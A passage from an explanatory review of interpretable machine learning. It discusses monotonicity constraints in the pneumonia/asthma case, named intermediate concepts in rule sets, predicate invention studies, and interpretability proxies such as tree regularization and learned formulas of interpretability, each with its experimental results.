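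According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, people without medical training could question this rule, but the project's doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma often went straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that they also tended to seek help sooner.

The team could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural network, for instance by removing the feature. They chose logistic regression anyway, because they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, it might have learned to send them home.

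Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 9,847 patients, with a graph for each of 46 features and a heat map for each of ten pairs of features. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. An expert can repair such a model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

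A monotonicity constraint would have corrected the asthma error automatically, but only in part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and that without intensive care 25% of them would die, compared with 10% of the others. Intensive care cuts the death rate of the asthma patients to 5%. An unconstrained model whose only input is asthma predicts 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. If asthma isn't allowed to lower the predicted risk, the best fit to the data is 9.5% for everyone. This is safer than 5%, but far below the 25% that a hospital needs to know before it sends an asthma patient home. No constraint can recover that number, because every asthma patient in the data received intensive care.

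In a model with many features, some of the treatment effect could also shift to other features. For example, a model that can't use asthma to predict better survival might instead use wheezing, which is one of the 46 features. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining can change the graphs of correlated features. Editing one graph in a finished model leaves the others unchanged.

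Constraining asthma from the start would also have hidden the strange rule, so nobody would have asked the doctors about it, and the team might have trusted the neural network. A safer procedure is to train the model without constraints, ask experts about every violation, and only then decide which constraints to add.

Accuracy can help identify which violations deserve attention. The dementia and prostate cancer models lost no accuracy when researchers constrained them, as one would expect if most violations were noise. The asthma effect is real, and Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that learning it raises a model's test accuracy. If a constraint lowers accuracy on a large test set, the data probably contain a pattern that someone should explain. Whether to keep the constraint is a separate question. Caruana considers the model with the asthma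 effect left in good for health insurers, who presumably need to know what happens to patients under the usual care, but not for treatment decisions.

Treatment effects are harder to detect when they run in the expected direction. In the additive model, risk jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, although the jump may also be an artefact of the model. Requiring risk to rise with age would leave this jump in place but remove the apparent drop in risk above age 100, which is probably noise from very few patients.

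### Risks that rise at both ends

Some medical risks fall and then rise as a measurement increases. In the same pneumonia model, risk is low for body temperatures between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher below 36°C and much higher above 40.5°C. If the model were required to predict higher risk at higher temperatures, it could not rate a patient at 33°C as in more danger than one at 37°C. Blood pressure poses a similar problem because very low values also raise the risk.

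The simplest solution is to leave these features unconstrained. Alternatively, a designer can replace temperature with two features, the number of degrees above normal and the number below, and require the predicted risk to rise with both. Readers then know that moving further from normal in either direction raises the predicted risk, but someone has to decide what counts as normal.

A monotonic relationship can also hold for most patients but not for a subgroup. The heat map for age and cancer shows risk rising with age for patients without cancer and falling with age for those with it. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to differences between childhood and adult cancers. Applying the same monotonicity constraint on age to all patients could erase the difference between those with and without cancer.

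### Monotonicity as a rule of fairness

Some arguments for monotone models don't depend on the models being easier to understand. A lender may hold that nobody should get a worse score for paying off a debt, regardless of the patterns in the data. Vallon and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Wang and Gupta as an example of using monotonicity constraints to promote fairness by correcting violations of social norms. The lender's requirement concerns the model's outputs, so the right evidence that a model meets it is a proof of monotonicity rather than an experiment with readers.

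Someone still has to choose the direction of each monotonicity constraint. Vloothuis and Duivesteijn write in *RMI-RRG* that these constraints can make models more acceptable to society, but that researchers often assume which ones apply. They propose a procedure that draws on agreement in the scientific literature as well as the data. This procedure would not be enough to settle a fairness rule, because whether a lender may penalise frequent house moves is partly a moral question.

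The rule also protects applicants less than it seems to, because it only compares cases in which everything else stays the same. Someone who takes a better-paid job raises their income but resets their time in the job to zero, so a model that is increasing in both inputs can still lower their score. In the lattice example, an applicant with x = 0.5 and y = 1 scores 0.6. If a new job raises x to 0.8 and cuts y to 0, the score falls to 0.42.

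## Compositionality and named intermediate concepts

A monotone model can still have more rules than anyone can keep track of. Compositional explanations are meant to help by defining a concept such as "metabolic risk" once and reusing it in several rules. Once a reader has worked out that a patient has metabolic risk, they can forget the blood pressure, blood sugar and waist measurements and remember only a single cognitive chunk when applying the next rule.

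Naming a concept can also shorten the explanation, and the saving is easy to calculate. Suppose a concept combines k conditions and occurs r times. Spelling it out each time takes kr conditions, while naming it takes k for the definition and one for each use. The difference is

kr − (k + r) = (k − 1)(r − 1) − 1

A concept with only two conditions has to occur at least three times before naming it saves anything.

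### One decision set written two ways

In an experiment about aliens from *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), "windy" means that an alien is checking the news or coughing. The table uses this concept in a small decision set with made-up rules about what the alien wants to eat.

| | Concept named | Concept spelled out |
|---|---|---|
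| Definition | checking the news or coughing → windy | – |
| Rule | windy and weekend → vegetables | (checking the news or coughing) and weekend → vegetables |
| Rule | windy and snowing → grains | (checking the news or coughing) and snowing → grains |
| Rule | sleepy → fruit | sleepy → fruit |

Both versions contain seven conditions, so naming "windy" adds a line without reducing the number of conditions. Suppose the alien is coughing at the weekend. With the named version, a reader finds "coughing" in the definition, remembers "windy", and then looks for the rule that combines windy with the weekend. With the other version, they scan for "coughing", find it in two rules and pick the one that mentions the weekend. The named version should be quicker only for someone who already knows that coughing counts as windy.

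### Recipes and medicines for aliens

In 2019, Lage and colleagues measured how much intermediate concepts, length and repetition burden a reader. They invented aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge, and each question concerned a different alien. Participants read that a machine learning system had worked out each alien's food preferences in one domain and which drugs suited its symptoms in the other. The researchers wrote the decision sets by hand to resemble ones that an algorithm might learn.

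Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they recommended a food or drug that fitted the rules. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted them. In the counterfactual task, they were given a change to one fact about the alien and had to say whether this changed the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation.

Lage and colleagues ran three experiments in each domain:

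- Length: decision sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each rule's output had 2 or 5 terms.
- Concepts: decision sets used 1, 3 or 5 concepts, either named or spelled out.
- Repetition: each input condition appeared between 2 and 5 times.

They recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the tasks. They asked participants to put accuracy first and speed second. The table shows the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers only. An asterisk marks effects that remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

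| Change to the decision set | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2* |
| One more term in each output | +1.6 | +2.4* |
| One more concept | +5.9* | +6.0* |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −7.9* | −13.0* |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Lage and colleagues write that length had significant effects only for recipes, but the p-values in their table suggest this was true of medicines instead. For the number of lines, p is about 0.00001 for medicines and 0.003 for recipes.

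Concepts added the most time. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9. Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should worry more about length and new concepts and less about repetition, which researchers often try to reduce by making rules overlap less. The evidence on repetition is weaker than this advice suggests. The estimate for medicines is 1.9 seconds per repetition, more than an extra line added, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

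The researchers expected naming concepts to save time compared with long clauses that repeat the same conditions, but people answered faster when the concepts were spelled out. In an earlier version of the research that used only verification, Narayanan and colleagues also found that participants seemed to prefer one complex line to several simpler ones.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. With spelled-out concepts, the estimated odds of a correct answer were 22% lower for medicines (p = 0.09) and 16% lower for recipes (p = 0.22). This is weak evidence of a difference, but people who read the spelled-out versions may have been faster partly because they were less careful.

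Participants also rated the spelled-out versions as slightly easier to use, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale for medicines and 0.12 for recipes. Lage and colleagues warn that online workers may prefer whatever lets them finish sooner, because that raises their hourly pay.

Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, depending on the experiment, and participants answered them less accurately. Lage and colleagues suspect that participants first simulated the original case and then reasoned about the change.

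### How much of the gap length could explain

Naming a concept also added a line for its definition. In the concept experiments, each decision set had four lines when its concepts were spelled out and five, seven or nine when they were named, an average of three more.

If each line took as long as it did in the length experiments, three lines would take 3.0 seconds for recipes and 3.5 for medicines. Length would then explain about 38% of the gap for recipes and 27% for medicines.

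This rough estimate may well be too low. In a long decision set, a reader can skip most of the rules that don't apply, but Lage and colleagues designed the concept questions so that participants needed every concept to find the answer and so couldn't skip the definitions. If reading a definition takes 2.6 seconds for recipes or 4.3 seconds for medicines, the extra lines explain the whole gap.

The estimate could also be too high, because spelling out a concept makes the remaining lines longer. Longer lines should slow readers down and offset part of the benefit of having fewer lines. Lage and colleagues say that people could scan input conditions quickly, so this effect may be small.

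The number of concepts could help separate these explanations. If extra lines cause the gap, it should be about five times as large with five concepts as with one. If people find named explanations confusing, the gap might be the same size for any number of concepts. The published regression can't distinguish the two, because it estimates one average gap for all numbers of concepts.

The increase of about 6 seconds per concept needs similar care. Participants had to use every concept, so adding one gave them more to work out even when it was spelled out. A concept that a reader can ignore might add much less time.

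### Invented predicates

Logic programs allow a more direct test of whether it helps to define a concept once. A logic program consists of rules about relations, or predicates, such as "X is the father of Y". Some learning algorithms can invent predicates. For example, an algorithm given only "father" and "mother" might invent "parent" and use it to define "grandparent".

In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language. The students read definitions of four family relations, with and without an extra predicate that meant "parent". This predicate was labelled only p1, and the relation they had to work out was labelled only p. For each relation, they answered seven questions, such as whether it held between two people in a family tree.

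Schmid and colleagues measure the length of a program by counting every occurrence of a predicate or variable. The rule "X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of Z and Z is the father of Y" counts as nine, with three predicates and six mentions of a person. Applying their definition to the four programs gives these totals:

| Relation | Without "parent" | With "parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 |
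| Grandparent | 36 | 21 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 |

The extra predicate makes the definition of "grandfather" slightly longer but cuts "great-grandparent" to a quarter of its length by replacing eight rules with three. If shorter definitions are easier to understand, the predicate should help readers most with "great-grandparent".

The extra predicate did not help in general. For "great-grandparent", one group of students scored about 1.6 questions out of seven higher with it, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.09). These students saw the abstract labels q1 and q2 instead of "father" and "mother", and had not been asked to name the relation before answering. Schmid and colleagues regard this as the hardest condition, so help might plausibly matter most there. But the 78 students were split into eight groups of only about ten, and one marginal result among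 several comparisons could easily be chance.

Familiar names seem to have helped more. Average scores were higher for all four relations when the rules used "father" and "mother", although the difference was significant only for "grandfather" (p = 0.03). Students who correctly named a relation also got more questions about it right. For "ancestor", those who named it correctly got 5.75 questions right on average, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name.

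That doesn't show that finding a name causes understanding. Asking students to think of a name before they answered had no general benefit, so the ability to name a relation may just be a sign that someone has understood it. On the other hand, about a third of the 16 computer science students in a pilot study made notes on their papers, and some of them had named the relations before answering without being told to.

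"Ancestor" was the hardest relation, even though, without the extra predicate, its definition was less than a third as long as that of "great-grandparent". The definition of "ancestor" is recursive: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of an ancestor of Y. This makes the definition short, but a reader may have to apply the same rule several times. Every student also had "ancestor" last, so tiredness may have contributed.

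### When an explanation makes people worse

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard called ultra-strong machine learning. A system meets it if people who study what the system has learned do better than people who study only the examples. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues credit earlier work by their group with the first demonstration.

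In that experiment, students tried to work out a relation with the same structure as "grandparent" in a made-up chemistry. Only one of 22 wrote correct rules. The other 21 answered an average of 1.8 of seven questions correctly from the examples alone, and 5.2 after they saw rules that a computer had learned. This is a large benefit, but it comes from having explicit rules. The computer's rules apparently did not use an invented predicate, because there were four of them, as in the spelled-out version of "grandparent".

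Ai and colleagues then asked when learned rules do harm. They used the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses but looks different, so that people would not rely on their experience of that game. An algorithm learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. These rules use the concept of a pair, which is a winning line where a player holds two cells and the third is empty. The rule for winning in two moves is to choose a move that gives the player two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player doesn't have to consider every possible reply.

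Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation must fall within a "cognitive window", which has two limits. One concerns how many programs a learner would have to search through. Suppose there are m templates for rules, p predicates to put into them, and at most j conditions per rule. Each rule then has one slot for its conclusion and up to j for its conditions, which gives at most m·p^(1+j) possible rules. If everyone in a group can understand at most n rules, the limit for that group is

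B = mⁿ p^((1+j)n)

With four templates, two predicates and two conditions, there are 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules. The limit, B, is 1,024 programs for people who can manage two rules and about a million for people who can manage four. The strategy for winning in three moves needs seven rules, so its class contains about 34 billion programs. Ai and colleagues predict that an explanation does harm if its program belongs to a class larger than B.

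If the templates and predicates stay the same, comparing a program with B only requires checking whether it has more than n rules. The formula also shows how a new concept can help or hurt. A third predicate raises the number of possible rules from 32 to 108, which makes the search harder. But if it also reduces the program from four rules to two, the number of possible programs falls from about a million to 11,664.

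The second limit concerns the work of applying the explanation, which Ai and colleagues measure by adding up the symbols in every expression the program evaluates, much as Friedler and colleagues count operations. They predict no benefit from the explanation unless this total is lower than the total for a solution that uses the fewest basic concepts, which here are the legal moves and what counts as a win.

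They tested these predictions with 58 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk who initially performed neither very well nor very badly. Half trained on example positions with the correct answers, and the other half also saw explanations in words and pictures.

| Moves needed to win | Result with explanations | Ai and colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|
| One | No observable effect | No cheaper to apply than the basic solution |
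| Two | Better than training on examples alone (p = 0.028) | Short and cheap to apply |
| Three | Worse than before the explanation (p = 0.005) | Too many rules to learn |

The three-move strategy is compositional because it reuses the rule for winning in two moves, but this did not help people who had not yet mastered the two-move rule. Participants had only nine training positions, three for each type of win, and none of them gave a good written description of the three-move strategy. Ai and colleagues think performance fell because people learned only part of the strategy.

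The results fit the theory but do not test it independently. Ai and colleagues used the number of concepts people mentioned when describing the three-move strategy to estimate how many rules they could manage, then used that estimate to explain why the same strategy did harm. A sample of students, with only nine in the main analysis, was too small to show a clear effect. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had produced no consistent effects.

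Both groups also learned what a pair was before they started, so the experiment doesn't show whether naming that concept helped. Testing this would require giving one group an explanation that described each pair in full.

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) connects the cognitive window to Michie's earlier idea of a "human window", a class of programs with the right balance between storage and computation. Named concepts shift this balance, since a reader has to store what "pair" means but then has less to compute. A reader who has to look up the definition every time gets little of this benefit.

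### Curves made from familiar parts

Experiments with curves give stronger evidence that people expect composition. *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people understand a complicated curve by breaking it into simpler ones. For example, the curve of carbon dioxide in the air over time is a steady rise plus a yearly cycle.

They formalise this with Gaussian processes, which define a probability distribution over possible curves. A Gaussian process has a kernel, k(x, x′), which specifies how the curve's values at two points x and x′ vary together. A linear kernel produces straight lines and a periodic kernel produces repeating waves. *Communicating Compositional Patterns* explains that adding or multiplying valid kernels always gives another valid kernel, so one can build complex kernels from simple ones. The kernel for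 carbon dioxide is

k(x, x′) = k_linear(x, x′) + k_periodic(x, x′)

Schulz and colleagues found that people preferred compositional continuations of a curve to non-compositional ones, and judged compositional curves to be more predictable than otherwise similar ones.

People's preference for the compositional continuation hardly depended on which model had produced the curve. *A Self-Supervised Framework for Function Learning and Extrapolation* (2021) reports that in Schulz and colleagues' first experiment, people chose that continuation at least 71% of the time when the curve came from the compositional model and 68% of the time when it came from the other model. A reader with this bias may grasp a compositional model quickly but see structure in other models that isn't there. *The Human Kernel* (2015) reports a related bias towards smooth or simple functions, even compared with statistical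 models that tend to penalise complexity too heavily.

These results don't contradict Lage and colleagues' experiments with aliens. People who looked at curves had no definitions to read and had seen straight lines and waves many times before. They also only had to choose or judge a curve, while participants in the alien experiments had to apply rules correctly.

### Familiarity, reuse and practice

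The concepts in these studies differed in familiarity. Narayanan and colleagues' example defines "windy" arbitrarily, and the word's usual meaning could mislead a reader. Every student already had the concept "parent", although they had to recognise it behind the label p1. Lage and colleagues ask whether the familiarity of a new concept affects the burden that naming it places on readers. A doctor who reads "metabolic risk" may not need the definition if the model uses the term in its usual sense.

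Naming a concept is more useful when people reuse it, either within an explanation or from one explanation to the next. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, each named concept appeared only twice after its definition. If the concept had two conditions, as "windy" does, naming it didn't shorten the explanation. Participants also met a new alien in every question, so they had no reason to remember earlier definitions. The experiments therefore measured the burden of learning concepts but gave participants almost no chance to benefit from knowing them.

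With practice, most people can combine things they have learned separately. In *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines* (2024), participants learned functions that transformed pictures of cars. They applied individual functions with high accuracy, and most of their answers were still correct when they had to combine functions. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, people learned to map symbols to locations and then faced new combinations. In the second half of the experiment, 72% of participants performed above chance, while the rest did not show that they could combine what they had learned. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* reports results that appear to support the idea that people reuse concepts they built earlier as ready-made parts.

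These findings suggest that a named version should be slower to use at first and faster once readers know its concepts. No participant in the alien experiments worked with one decision set long enough to show this. A better test would give people the same rules for several dozen questions, use familiar names for some participants and arbitrary ones for others, and display the spelled-out version over as many lines as the named one. It could also highlight the input conditions inside definitions, since Lage and colleagues suspect that named versions were slower partly because they were harder to scan.

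The answer may well differ between readers of the same model. A nurse who applies a set of rules every day can learn its concepts once and use them for years, while a patient who reads a single explanation has to learn the same definitions and may never need them again.

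## Proxies as training objectives, and how often they disagree

A nurse and a patient may need different versions of the same rules, but a training algorithm has no access to their judgements. It minimises a number, so designers often build a proxy for interpretability into training. This is riskier than reporting the proxy afterwards, because the algorithm will accept any model with a good score, even if the score is unrelated to how readable the model is.

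The usual method is a penalty, as in lasso regression and SLIM: training adds λ times the proxy to the prediction error. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and colleagues express the same idea as a probability. They look for the model M that maximises

p(X | M) × p(M)

Here p(X | M) measures how well the model M explains the data X, and p(M) is a prior that favours interpretable models. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, −log p(X | M) − log p(M), whose second term is the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 per node, for example, each extra node multiplies the prior by e^(−0.1), or about 0.9. This factor is an assumption about what readers find interpretable, so data about patients can't correct it if it is wrong.

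### Two trees in opposite order

The choice of proxy can determine which model wins. Suppose two decision trees are equally accurate. The first is balanced and has 7 nodes, so every case passes through two splits. The second is a chain with 11 nodes. It sends 80% of cases to a leaf at the first split, 5% at each of the next three, and the last 5% at the fifth. Its mean path length is

0.8 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.5

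A penalty on nodes favours the balanced tree, and a penalty on mean path length favours the chain.

Mean path length also depends on the cases a tree is used on. If a share q of cases leaves the chain at the first split and the rest divide equally between the other four exits, the chain's mean path length is 3.5 − 2.5q. The chain therefore has the shorter mean path only if q is above 60%. At a hospital where half of the patients leave at the first split, the chain's mean is 2.25, so the balanced tree has the shorter mean path.

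In the user studies of tree size, depth mattered most for classifying a single case and the number of leaves mattered more for searching the whole tree, so the studies don't settle which proxy to use.

### Training a network to resemble a small tree

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, used mean path length to train neural networks, which have no paths of their own. Their method, tree regularization, computes the penalty in three steps:

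1. Run the network on a set of training inputs and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree that imitates these predictions, and prune it.
3. Count the splits that each input passes through in the tree, and take the average.

They chose path length over node count because node count might penalise an accurate tree that handles most cases quickly but needs more steps for a few outliers. The chain in the example above is such a tree.

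Like a count of features, the penalty has no useful gradient (slope) for training to follow. A tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves the tree as it was, and occasionally it alters the tree abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, much smaller network to estimate the path length. Its input is the complete list of the first network's weights W, and its output is an estimate Ω̂(W) of the true path length Ω(W). They trained it to minimise

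Σ (Ω(Wⱼ) − Ω̂(Wⱼ))²

plus a small penalty on its own weights. The sum covers 50 or 100 sets of weights for which they had computed the true path length. Because the estimate changes smoothly with W, it has a gradient that can guide the first network.

The first network may have thousands of weights, so 100 examples are very few. Wu and colleagues added randomly generated weights and weights from separate training runs to the examples, and discarded examples from early in training that no longer resembled the current network. Training took less than twice as long as with an ordinary squared penalty on the weights.

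The tests of tree regularization covered an artificial problem, speech recordings, and the records of patients with sepsis or HIV. The measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the artificial problem, tree-regularized networks reached an AUC of nearly 0.9 with a mean path length of 10. Networks with penalties on the size of their weights needed a path length of more than 25.

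The sepsis results show how much the penalty can reduce accuracy. The network predicted five outcomes at once. The table gives the sum of the path lengths for all five and the AUC for one of them, which was whether the patient needed mechanical ventilation.

| Penalty strength λ | Total path length | AUC for ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 0.88 |
| 70 | 61 | 0.88 |
| 2,000 | 48 | 0.83 |
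| 5,000 | 26 | 0.68 |
| 8,000 | 13 | 0.50 |

A moderate penalty cut the path length by a third without reducing accuracy, but the strongest penalty left the network no better than guessing. Logistic regression reached 0.82 with a total of 32. So for this outcome, the penalised network did not clearly beat a much simpler model once the trees were short.

The tree also only approximates the network, agreeing with it on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the outcome predicted. Agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital, where a doctor who followed the tree perfectly would get a different answer from the network for about one patient in five. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, argue that perfect agreement would in some sense be undesirable, because the network should do better than the tree on difficult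 cases. But a doctor may most want an explanation in those cases.

### One clinician's opinion

Wu and colleagues did only a small human check. They showed the sepsis trees to one clinician, who said the trees helped him understand what the models might be doing and decide whether to trust them. He found the ventilation tree sensible because it used measures of breathing quality. The tree for deaths in hospital assigned a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with it, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. For the HIV model, clinical collaborators confirmed that two prominent features were useful predictors.

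This is some evidence that the trees can help an expert question a model. The abstract of *Beyond Sparsity* claims that the models are easier for humans to simulate, but nobody timed people using the trees or counted their mistakes. The 2019 paper measures simulatability by mean path length, which training had minimised, so a good score shows that the optimisation worked.

Wu and colleagues also describe trees with path lengths of up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand. The largest trees in Piltaver and colleagues' survey had 11 leaves, so no path could exceed ten splits.

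### Simplifying the wrong patients

An average can improve while the difficult part of a model stays just as difficult. Suppose a network's decisions are approximated by two trees, with a mean path of 2 splits for surgical patients and 8 for everyone else. Training can cut the sum of the two means from 10 to 8 by giving every surgical patient the same prediction. This makes the model useless for surgical patients, and the tree for everyone else is no easier to read.

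Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, saw this happen in an artificial problem with two groups. When they penalised the sum, one group ended up with a single prediction for everyone. They proposed penalising only the group with the longest mean path. In the hospital example, the penalty would be 8 whether or not the surgical tree collapsed, so training would gain nothing by collapsing it. (They call this an L0 penalty, but it takes a maximum and doesn't count non-zero elements. Mathematicians usually call it an L∞ norm.)

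Penalising one group at a time made training about nine times longer. Wu and colleagues believe two groups alternated, one becoming more complex while the penalty simplified the other. They solved this by spreading the penalty over a few of the most complex groups.

They also found the original method less reliable than the 2017 results had suggested. In 2017, a strong penalty led to stable trees, and seven of ten runs on the artificial problem produced the same structure. But they found that the second network's estimates were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and repeated runs often ended with different models. Some of the noise came from computing the proxy, because their software tested a random selection of features when it built a tree, so the same network could receive a different path length each time. When they fixed the random choices, the mean squared error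 of the estimates fell from 0.116 to 0.024.

### Ranking 1,750 models by four proxies

To find out how much the choice of proxy matters, Lage and colleagues first trained many models that were all accurate enough to use. They trained 500 decision trees on each of three datasets: artificial data, data on poisonous mushrooms, and census data on whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. On a fourth dataset, about types of forest cover, they trained 250 neural networks. Since nobody can read such a network directly, they explained its predictions with small trees, each of which imitated the network only for inputs similar to the one being explained.

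They then scored every model on four proxies:

- mean path length
- mean number of distinct features on a path
- number of nodes
- number of features the model uses

For each pair of proxies, Lage and colleagues took the best model under one and looked up its rank under the other. A rank of 0 means that the same model is best under both, and a rank of 200 means that 200 other models do better under the second proxy. They conclude that using the wrong proxy can mean seriously misranking the best model. The pattern was very different for the artificial and real data, so an artificial dataset may be a poor guide to how much proxies will disagree elsewhere.

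They next tested whether a rough estimate of the right proxy is more useful for choosing a model than an accurate calculation of a different one. They treated one proxy as the truth and estimated it from a small sample of inputs. Choosing a model by this estimate could work better than using another proxy computed accurately, although the neural networks required larger samples.

The simulation somewhat understates the noise in human measurements. Path length is exact for each input, so the only noise in the simulation comes from which inputs the researcher draws. With people, there is more noise because two readers can take very different times to answer the same question about the same tree.

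### Searching by response time

Lage and colleagues also ran the search with people. They measured how long participants took to work out a tree's prediction, and gave a higher prior to trees with shorter times. Testing all 500 trees would have been too expensive, so they used a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to estimate the times for untested trees from those for similar trees. They then tested the tree with the lowest value of

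estimated time − uncertainty

Suppose the estimate for one tree is 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and for another it is 22 seconds with an uncertainty of 6. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 18 and 16, so the search tests the second tree. That tree might be much faster, and testing it will also improve the estimates for similar trees.

The participants were machine learning graduate students and postdocs, seven for the census data and nine for the mushroom data. They answered eight questions about each of ten trees, and the search used their response times to pick the next tree. Response times fell as the search progressed. It arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and at one with the fewest features for the census data.

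Lage and colleagues suggest that different notions of interpretability matter on different datasets, which is plausible, but their evidence is weak. Each search ran only once with people and tested ten of 500 trees, so another run might have ended at a different tree. With so few participants, the differences in response time were not statistically significant.

Practice could also explain part of the improvement. To check this, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times, and that person's average time fell by about two seconds. They consider this small compared with the differences between trees, but other people may learn faster.

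Lage and colleagues had hoped to recruit participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk but abandoned the plan after a pilot. In the pilot, 33 people used a tree with a medium path length and 24 used one with a long path length. The tree with longer paths had a slightly lower mean time (30.9 seconds, compared with 31.6) but a higher median time (30.3 seconds, compared with 26.9). Individual times varied too much for either comparison to mean much, and a full search with groups of this size would have cost about $1,000.

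Even $1,000 would probably not have been enough to get a reliable answer. The standard errors in the pilot were about 3.0 and 2.3 seconds. If individuals vary as much as these figures imply, detecting a three-second difference between two trees with 80% probability would take roughly 370 people per tree. At the pilot's rate of $2 each, that is about $1,500 for a single comparison. If the same people use every tree, the noise falls considerably because differences between fast and slow readers are removed, but those people have to come back for each new tree.

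### A formula for interpretability

Another option is to collect people's answers once and fit a proxy to them. Virgolin and three colleagues did this in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, using mathematical formulas instead of trees. They collected 2,672 answers, eight from each of 334 people. Half of the questions were about what a formula would output, and half were about how it would behave as one variable changed, such as whether it could become negative.

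They grouped answers about similar formulas and multiplied the share of correct answers in each group by people's average confidence. After they dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, 73 data points remained. A linear model fitted to these points gives an interpretability score, as a percentage:

score = 79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5o − 3.4n − 4.5c

Here s is the total number of variables, constants and operations, o is the number of operations, n is the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sines and square roots, and c measures how deeply these are nested inside each other.

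Adding another variable to a sum raises s by 2 and o by 1, which lowers the score by 0.9 points. Wrapping the most deeply nested part of a formula in one more cosine raises all four counts by 1, which lowers the score by 8.6 points, more than adding nine variables does. A proxy based on size alone would rank the cosine and the nine variables in the opposite order, because the cosine adds one component and the variables add eighteen.

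The score explained only about half of the variation between groups, and it combines different abilities. A formula on which everyone is correct but unsure can score the same as one on which everyone is certain but half are wrong.

The researchers then used the score to guide an algorithm that evolves formulas to fit data, and compared the results with those from the same algorithm guided by size. On 13 datasets, at the same level of trade-off, the formulas found with the score were mostly more accurate than those found with size or about as accurate. They were often slightly longer but used fewer sines, logarithms and similar operations. The researchers call them arguably more interpretable, but they based this on their own reading of examples and did not ask new participants to compare the formulas.

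The gain in accuracy may have little to do with how easily people can read the formulas. The researchers suspect that a score based on four counts lets more kinds of formula survive during the search, which helps the algorithm avoid settling on a poor solution too early. The search could also use logarithms and exponentials, which were not in the survey, so the score treats them as equally hard to read as the sines and roots that were.

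### A proxy for each reader

A single proxy for everybody can't capture differences between readers. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, fitted a separate proxy for each person while the learning algorithm was running. The person saw two formulas at a time and chose the more interpretable one. A small neural network learned from these choices and scored the algorithm's new formulas. To save effort, the program showed the person the formulas whose scores were most uncertain. A run took about ten minutes.

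Sixty-one engineering students used the program to predict house prices in Boston, credit risk in Germany, or both. Their proxies ranked formulas similarly on average, though some pairs of students disagreed considerably. The average distance between two students' rankings was about 0.13, where 0 means identical rankings and 1 is what random ordering would give. The students' rankings were on average 0.2 from the 2020 formula's ranking and 0.25 from a ranking by size. Some of this agreement arose because each student's network was first trained to imitate the 2020 formula.

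At the end, students compared formulas from their own run with similarly accurate ones from runs guided by the 2020 formula or by size, without knowing which were which. Among the more complex formulas, they preferred their own to the size-guided ones by about 20 percentage points for Boston, but preferred the size-guided ones by about 7 points for German credit. For simpler formulas, the choice of proxy hardly mattered. Virgolin and colleagues describe the overall advantage as only marginal, partly because the students weren't experts and didn't know what the variables meant.

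The screen also displayed each formula's size, which may have encouraged students to pick the shorter one. The program learned which formulas students considered interpretable, not which ones they could use correctly. Some of the online workers studied by Fürnkranz and colleagues had apparently misread the rules they judged, so a proxy trained on people's choices can reproduce such misunderstandings.

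*Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023) applies the same idea to images, using a reward model trained on human feedback to guide a classifier towards meaningful prototypes. A learned proxy of this kind can score thousands of candidates quickly, but its scores are estimates. The harder an algorithm searches for high scores, the more likely it is to find models whose scores are too high, so researchers should test the final model on people who did not supply the feedback.

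### When to pay for participants

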